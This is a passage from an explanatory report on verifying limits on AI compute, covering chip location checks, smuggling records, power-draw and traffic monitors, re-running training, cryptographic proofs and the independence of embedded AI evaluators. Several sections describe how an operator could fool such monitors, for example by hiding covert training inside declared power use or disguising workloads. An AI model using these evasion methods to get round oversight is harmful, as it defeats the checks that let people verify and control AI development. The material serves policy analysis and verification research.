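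After comparing several methods, CSET judges that these signals, backed by physical inspections, would work best. It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise costs for smugglers, but finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks have received too little attention. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

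A chip can respond to a location check only if it is switched on and connected. If it doesn't respond, it may be in a smuggler's data centre, but it may also be broken or in a warehouse, so somebody has to go and look. The checks also depend on a secret key inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, and Scher and Thiergart think chips will probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on these checks.

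Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, because a company can rent chips in another country. A US export rule from November 2026 deals with some of this remote use.

### Purchase records and whistleblowers

Investigators can sometimes find unregistered chips through purchase and export records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, bundled into much larger contracts. It also identified 50 export shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. These numbers are much smaller than Epoch's estimate of total smuggling, but investigators can pursue the names in each record. American authorities have also put tracking devices in some server shipments that they thought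 smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report cited in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025).

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would also require credible reports to be investigated within 60 days and forbid employers to retaliate. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives.

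Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large site than a small one. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden data centre has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If only five know, it is about 10%. These figures are invented. In a country that treats such reports as treason, the chance per person could be far lower, and offering whistleblowers a share of an American fine might not change that.

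### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require companies to track advanced AI chips they export. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

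On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed approved including the Act in the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the text had changed little. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act leaves the method of tracking open. The committee's March version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The mechanism could be a location signal or just a periodic audit at the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners can prepare for periodic audits and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The sampling calculation also depends on owners not knowing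 which chips inspectors will check. ZDNet Korea reports that the department could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

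Nvidia then weakened the industry's case by adopting a form of tracking itself. On 30 November it announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during audits.

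According to Infobae, Nvidia also said in October that the known diversion of controlled products was "insignificant" compared with the capacity China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's middle estimate, in which smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power.

Other critics worry about security. Nvidia has said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, says the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders a chip. The lobbyist Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, still expects tracking to create new vulnerabilities and impose large costs on trusted companies. He would rather vet customers more carefully and supervise resellers. The government can do both while also tracking chips, and even careful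 vetting can't show where a chip went after the sale.

Without a kill switch, the government could learn that a chip was in China but could not turn it off. In 2027, Foster plans to propose a stricter bill that would require an advanced chip to verify its licence before operating.

China has objected to chip tracking as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In November 2026, Beijing accused Washington of using the investigations into Nvidia as a pretext for a blockade, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. China would presumably also object to location checks under a compute agreement if an American company ran the servers. CSET recommends that a certified third party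 run them, but the US government would do the certifying.

The Act would do little to enforce a cap on American companies, because the March version covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Company A could keep 100,000 undeclared chips in Ohio without violating the Act.

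## Can the use of declared chips be checked without exposing secrets?

Inspectors who know where every chip is still have to find out what the chips are doing. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the transparency-security tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to catch cheating, but not so much that one side could exploit the knowledge in a war, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

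Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements similarly covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

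Coe and Vaynman model a state that could arm secretly and a rival that watches it. If the rival has only spies and satellites, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The right side is what the first state expects to gain by cheating. Its secret programme costs k in each period and succeeds with probability λ. Success leaves the state better off by G than if its rival had caught and punished it. The left side is what the state expects to lose. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or a war. The state loses S if the programme succeeds, because success reveals it, or if the rival detects the programme first, with probability τ. As in the central bank example, δ is the weight on the next period.

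With made-up values of δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 50 and k = 0.5, the rival needs at least a 38% chance of detecting the programme in each period. If spies and satellites give it a 20% chance, inspectors have to make up the difference. But if the inspectors also learn where to strike, the rival may gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the first state will not let them in.

### What an inspector could give away

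An AI company's most valuable secrets include its models' weights and its training methods. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model without paying to train it. Methods are harder to protect because they can be described in so little data. An inspection device that secretly leaked 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years to send a model with a trillion parameters of eight bits each, but only 80 seconds to send a ten-kilobyte description of a better training method.

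Satellites can detect large data centres, but a building full of chips that train models looks much like one full of chips that serve customers. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a wider version of this difficulty, in which states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its valuable civilian ones. An agreement that lets companies keep serving customers therefore needs evidence of what happens inside the building.

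### From job logs to a published percentage

In a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), an outside auditor sees a company's records, and everyone else sees only a few percentages. Lifland thinks publishing the percentages is desirable but not essential, so two rivals could in principle exchange them privately.

In Larsen and Dean's procedure, the company first logs every job with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also names the owner, the code and the data. Because AI agents can start jobs themselves, each entry has to link to the agent that launched the job and to any jobs or agents that the job launched. For customer requests, the company records which model answered, how much text it processed and whether the conversation will be used for training. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to. That exception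 protects customers, but the auditor can then tell how much computing those requests took without knowing what it was for.

The company then converts all the chip-hours to H100-equivalents, and the conversion rate can change the percentage. Suppose a company owns 500,000 H100s and 200,000 newer chips, and does its capabilities research on 60,000 of the newer ones. If each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, the research uses 15% of the company's computing power, but if each counts as two, it uses 13.3%. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their conversion rates.

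Next, the company sorts the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and estimates how much compute sat idle, for instance in spare machines or racks not yet in use. It publishes the resulting shares with an account of its method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked.

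The random draw makes mislabelled projects hard to hide, as long as readers can recognise them. If a company spends 4% of its compute on real safety research and relabels another 5% as safety research, more than half of the sampled projects would be mislabelled. But a project that makes a model reason better, supposedly to study its safety, may look harmless in a short description.

Finally, an independent auditor checks that the disclosure is correct and complete. Lifland points out that a company could use another company's publicly available models to do research, and its own chip records would not show this.

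### How wrong could the percentage be?

Larsen and Dean write that this basic procedure is "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown". A company has little reason to distort a disclosure that has no consequences, but under a cap, every job it moves out of the capabilities category lets it do more research. They worry most about problems that can arise without deliberate lying, particularly the use of outside compute and generous labelling of borderline jobs. Staff could also hide work from executives, though making executives liable for false reports would at least give them a reason to look for it.

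Larsen and Dean argue that additional measures could bring the error as low as about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. This is their estimate, not an audit result. If it means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported using the proposed 15% for capabilities could really be using 21%. Company A, with a million chips, could then be using 210,000 of them for capabilities, 40% more than the 150,000 the cap allows.

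Such an audit could still easily tell 15% from 64%. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify today or in the near future. That seems right for a company that makes a large reallocation and wants others to believe it, but it is much more doubtful for one that stays a few percentage points over its limit.

### Measuring power from outside

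The company writes its own logs, so an inspector also needs evidence that the company cannot edit. The least intrusive evidence is the electricity a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson used some of the recordings to train a program to recognize permitted work, which here meant answering prompts or sitting idle. The program then flagged anything that looked different.

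The program was given no examples of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among customer work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Earlier programs learned from examples of training instead. Kimpson cites two such studies, in which accuracy was 97% and 98% in ordinary conditions, but detection fell as low as 43% against a disguise that was not among the program's examples. A monitor built only from recordings of permitted work doesn't need examples of every disguise, but the recordings must contain only that work. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can classify training as normal and raise no alarm. An inspector could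 avoid this by making the recordings on separate chips, as Baker and co-authors proposed in 2025, but those recordings would have to match the owner's chips closely enough.

The trial used one chip and a small model, and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat this detector. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine signals or ignore brief alarms.

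Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden computation a power meter could miss. The energy that an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. An owner can run the declared work cheaply, let the inspector assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. Leaving aside cooling and other overheads, the hidden work that this energy can pay for, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

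h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden.

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation might need, and r_hidden is the least that a hidden operation might need. For example, if the declared work uses half the capacity and needs between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, while hidden work needs 0.5, the owner could hide work worth 50% of capacity. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

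Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, hidden work on Nvidia's older A100 chips could equal 116% of declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in a simpler number format runs faster than the declared work. They also found a way to schedule jobs that hid at least 41%. The worst case fell to 5.9% if the inspector could impose further conditions, such as re-running the declared work under known settings. Across company A's million chips, 5.9% would still equal the work of 59,000 chips, although not every kind of hidden operation would help to train a model.

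A power probe is therefore better at detecting that a chip has started training than at proving how much it computed. It doesn't directly reveal weights or data, but other researchers have worked out a model's design from the magnetic field around a chip, so a sensor outside the chip can still expose some secrets.

### Recording traffic and wiping memory

Chips that train a model together usually exchange much more data than chips that serve customers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore includes limits on the links between chips as a possible check. A rack of chips may need only a few megabytes a second to exchange text with customers, but at 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day.

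Such limits reveal no content and would barely hinder an honest company, at least if its customers want text rather than video, but they may not work for long. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms, Ansari (2026) warns that training methods that need less communication are improving rapidly. Startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

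An inspector could learn more by recording the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that captures what goes in and out of a cluster so that inspectors can check it later. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes how such a record could stay secret. The company keeps the data, and the device sends the inspector only hashes of it, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data.

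Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The company has to load the matching data into a sealed computer inside its own building. That computer checks the data against the hash and reports only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a permitted model produced the traffic. The company can read every message before it leaves the building. Some mismatches will come from technical faults, so the two sides need an agreed way to investigate them.

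The working paper's target is for monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet published results from a complete system. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo Design describes a pilot it is building on a rack of H200s, with network recorders and equipment to re-run work. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing mechanisms on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat those mechanisms. The team will publish failures as well as successes.

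A company could also keep an undeclared model in a machine's memory and train it a little at a time. To prevent this, an inspector could require regular memory wipes. The inspector sends a starting number, from which the machine calculates enough further numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations. The machine has too little time to recalculate them, so it can answer only if it has stored them all, which leaves almost no room for a secret model.

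Extrapolating from tests on smaller hardware, Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a machine built around Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, or 43 minutes without the disks. In the tests, a one-terabyte disk alone took an hour and 35 minutes because it slowed sharply after writing about 12 gigabytes. A daily wipe would therefore be practical only if data centres kept their disks outside the machines or the firm found a faster method. The inspector would see only the numbers that replaced the original data.

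### Re-running part of the training

Re-running a job gives stronger evidence because it checks the calculation itself. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for regulators, extending a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues. As Ansari describes it, software on the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and records the snapshot's hash on a server that inspectors trust. The company must also keep its code and training data. Inspectors choose part of the run and repeat the recorded steps from one snapshot. If they reproduce the next snapshot, the company's account of that part is accurate.

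As with a chip registry, inspectors can check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen parts of the run all match, inspectors can be 95% confident that the company misreported less than 1% of the run. Repeating 1% of the work takes roughly 1% of the original computing power, plus storage for the company's snapshots.

A matching re-run shows that the declaration was correct but not that it was complete, so inspectors would still need power probes or traffic records to look for other work. The re-run can also show inspectors how much energy the declared work needs, which makes it harder for the owner to hide other work in the total power use.

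Repeating the training requires the weights, the code and the data, so it is far more intrusive than a power probe. Shavit suggested doing this on a neutral cluster of computers that both sides trust. Two companies in the same country might accept a cluster run by a government laboratory, but rival states would have to agree on who builds, guards and repairs it.

A re-run can also fail to match training that was honestly reported, because two chips may round the same calculation slightly differently, and over a long run these differences can grow into different weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a 2024 conference paper, addresses this problem so that an outside auditor can repeat a training job. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that making its own calculations exactly repeatable slows them by about 5%. Ansari still rates proof of training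 as needing research and development, because nobody has a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

The company could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to convince an inspector that a particular calculation produced a particular result, without revealing the private numbers that went into it. The inspector could then confirm that an approved model wrote a certain answer without the company showing anyone the model's weights, though most current systems reveal the model's general layout.

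These proofs have been slow to produce. A 2021 system took more than eight minutes to prove results for 20 images, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. At the time of that paper, practical proofs of training worked only for simple statistical methods such as linear regression.

Sampling could make it practical to check customer requests with proofs, according to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. One published system takes about 803 seconds on one chip to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, so a hundred chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If an inspector chose the requests at random and every proof succeeded, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. The hundred chips would be 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000.

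The working paper estimates by calculation, not by trial, that a model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as much computing for each proof. That would still be practical, but the estimate assumes that the computing needed keeps rising as slowly with model size as it has for small models. The calculation covers only answers to customers, and training is much harder to prove.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea. Their system audits a small fraction of a provider's requests, which reduces the number the provider can handle by less than 1%. It reliably caught simulated dishonest providers, such as those that substituted a cheaper model or overcharged for text. A provider trying to save money is easier to catch than a state with a secret research programme. Like a re-run, a proof cannot rule out undeclared work.

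### Chips that hold their owner to a rule

The most ambitious proposal builds the monitoring into the hardware. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, a design they call a flexHEG. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through the second processor, which could count operations across many chips and sign a statement about the total. An inspector could learn that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train without seeing the exact number, the weights or the training data. The chips could also show that no model trained on them had ever exceeded a limit.

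Any attempt to open the case would erase the secret key used to sign these statements. The owner or a regulator could also choose a setting that permanently disables the chip after tampering.

The second processor could enforce rules as well as report on them, so owners could use it to bind themselves. Company A, for example, could install a rule that blocks training runs above a certain size until January 2029. If the chip blocked any change to the rule before then, the rule would work like Schelling's burnt bridge, but with an end date. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states could similarly guarantee, for a limited time, that they will not build models more capable than existing ones.

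How firmly a fixed term binds depends on who controls software updates. Petrie and colleagues want the second processor to stop the chip unless it installs an update regularly, perhaps every three months, so that engineers can repair security flaws. But whoever writes the updates can also relax the rule. Under their design, that power could belong to the chip's owner alone or to a group of states jointly. The rule does not bind A if A can rewrite it alone, but requiring other states' approval gives them power over A's business, and they might refuse even a sensible change.

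The companion volume on engineering, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers both new chips and equipment that owners could add to existing ones. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. The added circuits may be small, since those in a related design for off-switches would take up less than 1% of an H100, according to Ansari. Nobody has published how much a chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through a second processor.

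Rivals would also have to trust the same device. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting all parties monitor the supply chain. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* argues that this will not be enough, because a manufacturer can alter a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The working paper proposes that each side use its own processors to check the other's results, and that both sides inspect only simple parts, such as the splitters that copy light from a cable. This plan seems safer for the next few years because it doesn't depend on a chip that nobody has built.

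### Which checks are ready?

In April 2026, Ansari rated the mechanisms on a four-step scale. The table shows those that could help check how owners use their chips.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| **Deployable now** | Cloud companies' billing records; software that sorts jobs by type when the owner cooperates; rough power monitoring; visits by inspectors |
| **Near term** | Sorting software that can withstand evasion; power monitoring combined with other signals to identify AI work |
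| **Needs research and development** | Operation counters inside chips; secure hardware that vouches for a job; proof of training; flexHEGs; off-switches |
| **Speculative** | Training runs that start only with several parties' digital approval; limits on links built into chips |

The mechanisms that rival states need most are among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common. Even if work had started in April 2026, the chips would not be common until some time between late 2031 and 2034. Equipment that fits existing data centres could be ready sooner, and some of the evidence is improving quickly. In April, Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw, but by November Kimpson had reported one, though only for a single chip.

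None of the checks has to be perfect. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors apply. Combining several weak checks also makes cheating harder to hide. If a power probe, a traffic record and a re-run each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, a cheat would escape all three only 12.5% of the time. Interviews with staff would add another chance of being caught.

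If inspectors still can't tell what chips are doing, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the owner to turn them off, and inspectors would check that they stay off. Power monitoring is much better suited to this than to counting operations, because a chip without power cannot compute. The rule would also give owners a reason to accept closer monitoring, since they could keep earning money only from chips whose use inspectors could verify.

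## Who should do the checking, and what keeps them independent?

A power probe or a job log is useful only if the person who reads it reports what it shows. Auditors may have a reason not to, because the company they examine usually hires and pays them. An experiment in India measured how much this arrangement affects what auditors report.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have yearly audits. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so one that disliked its readings could hire somebody else the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years. Their trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random and changed the auditors' terms in four ways:

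- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent agency repeated a random sample of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

The other 240 plants kept the old system, which proved largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but in the repeat measurements 59% did.

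Under the new terms, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ), and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

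The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than AI research, because honest engineers using the same instrument should get similar readings from a chimney. Honest auditors may disagree about whether a computing job counts as capabilities research, so repeat checks on a compute audit would need written rules for borderline jobs.

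### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Amodei wanted these embedded evaluators to report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI so far. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have offices at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly question a redaction as long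 as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Other evaluators have less independence. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has also hired the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

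Anthropic seems aware of the problem. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer pooled or government funding. Pooled funding would bring Anthropic's arrangement closer to the Gujarat system, but only if the company also stopped choosing its evaluators.

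An evaluator that a company chooses can still be independent. Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. That is encouraging, but the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill, since the company could decline to work with METR again.

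### OpenAI's evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models. OpenAI's terms are stricter than those METR has with Anthropic.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the team may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and speak only to staff OpenAI selects. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

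Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. The public learned about the shortfall on the 20% pledge from OpenAI's staff. Under this rule, an evaluator with the same sources would have had to find the figures in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm them. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could at least report the refusal.

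Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, but not results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full report will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. This restriction on publishing would be a serious gap under a compute cap, since a company that broke the cap would probably be training an unreleased model.

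| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Most of what risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| **Apollo at OpenAI** | Agreed models, code, data and training results | Two reports, with redactions and limits on staff accounts |
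| **Transluce at OpenAI** | A few models, selected tests and many transcripts | Findings about released models, with redactions |

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

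METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the footnote and Transluce's account support the article's criticism.

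Checkers need enough people and time as well as access. After the July attack on Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than human researchers. Even a well-staffed team might change nothing. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

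### Would any of them notice a breach of a compute cap?

The evaluations announced so far cover how models behave and how companies manage risks, not how companies divide their computing power. METR will see OpenAI's largest run in detail, but it can't tell from one run what share of its total computing power OpenAI uses for capabilities.

At Anthropic, METR is better placed to confirm a commitment such as the January start of pretraining, because it has broader access there and Amodei wants evaluators to check commitments. A full compute audit would also require access to the job scheduler, purchase records and contracts for rented chips.

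The ban on seeing model architecture could also make it harder for auditors to check training compute. Engineers often estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. An auditor who couldn't see the number of parameters would have to rely on chip-hours instead.

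A company may show auditors its compute figures without making them public. Anthropic cites compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that it can't share publicly but can show evaluators. A rival would then have to trust the auditor's verdict, or the company would have to agree to publish a few percentages, as in a verified compute allocation disclosure.

### The White House Accord and the state laws

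In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls, a board committee and independent external auditors. OpenAI presented its November assessments as part of this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, which suggests that the Accord requires much less than Altman asked for.

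The Accord is voluntary, and companies have so far chosen their own evaluators and negotiated what those evaluators may see and publish. There is no common standard for who pays them. A company that dismissed its auditor would be breaking a promise, but it could do so legally. OpenAI says the assessments cover safety controls, which would include compute only if a company had adopted a limit on it.

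State laws could make audits harder to avoid and auditors easier to check. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. In California, a bill introduced in 2025 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would take reports of misconduct and publish auditors' details so that the public could look up their records.

But Gujarat made audits compulsory and its regulator licensed the auditors, and most of the worst readings still never reached the regulator. If AI companies choose and pay their auditors under the state laws, they will be able to replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, as the factories could. An Illinois or California law would do more if it also let the state assign auditors and control their pay.

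These laws could still lead indirectly to audits of compute. California's SB 53 uses its threshold of 10^26 training operations only to decide which developers it covers. But if companies put compute disclosures in their safety frameworks, as Larsen and Dean propose, an auditor checking whether a company followed its framework would also have to check the disclosure.

### Private auditors, a national agency or international inspectors?

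Private evaluators have the most relevant expertise today, but they may also learn the most that they could leak. An evaluator who examines both A and B learns the research plans of two rivals and may later take a job with one of them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These should help, but they don't solve the basic problem that a private evaluator needs the company's permission to enter.

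A national agency doesn't need permission. Amodei's model is the supervisor who works inside a bank. In the United States, large national banks pay fees to their regulator but can't choose their examiners, so the industry can fund its supervision without controlling it. But supervisors can be too timid. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its staff had identified problems at the bank but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough.

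Agencies may also struggle to hire people who understand what they regulate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency that had to borrow experts from the companies it supervised could run the same risk.

One alternative is a federally funded research centre, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already do AI and cybersecurity work for the government, and their contracts restrict outside work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* points out that they therefore don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. They still depend on the government, which may have its own reasons to favour or punish a company.

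Politicians, like companies, can capture an agency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department suddenly required a licence for any foreigner to use two of Anthropic's models, after researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic responded by shutting both models down for everyone, and the public could not use one of them, Fable 5, again for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says it remains unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claims, and proposes that Congress create a review agency with safeguards against capture.

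The US government already has a review process, but it is secret. Under an executive order from June 2026, a group led by the National Security Agency can examine new models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, argues that officials could keep their tests classified while publishing the thresholds that trigger a review, as export controls have done for decades. She suggests compute as one possible threshold. The agency would then look at compute, but only to decide which models to examine.

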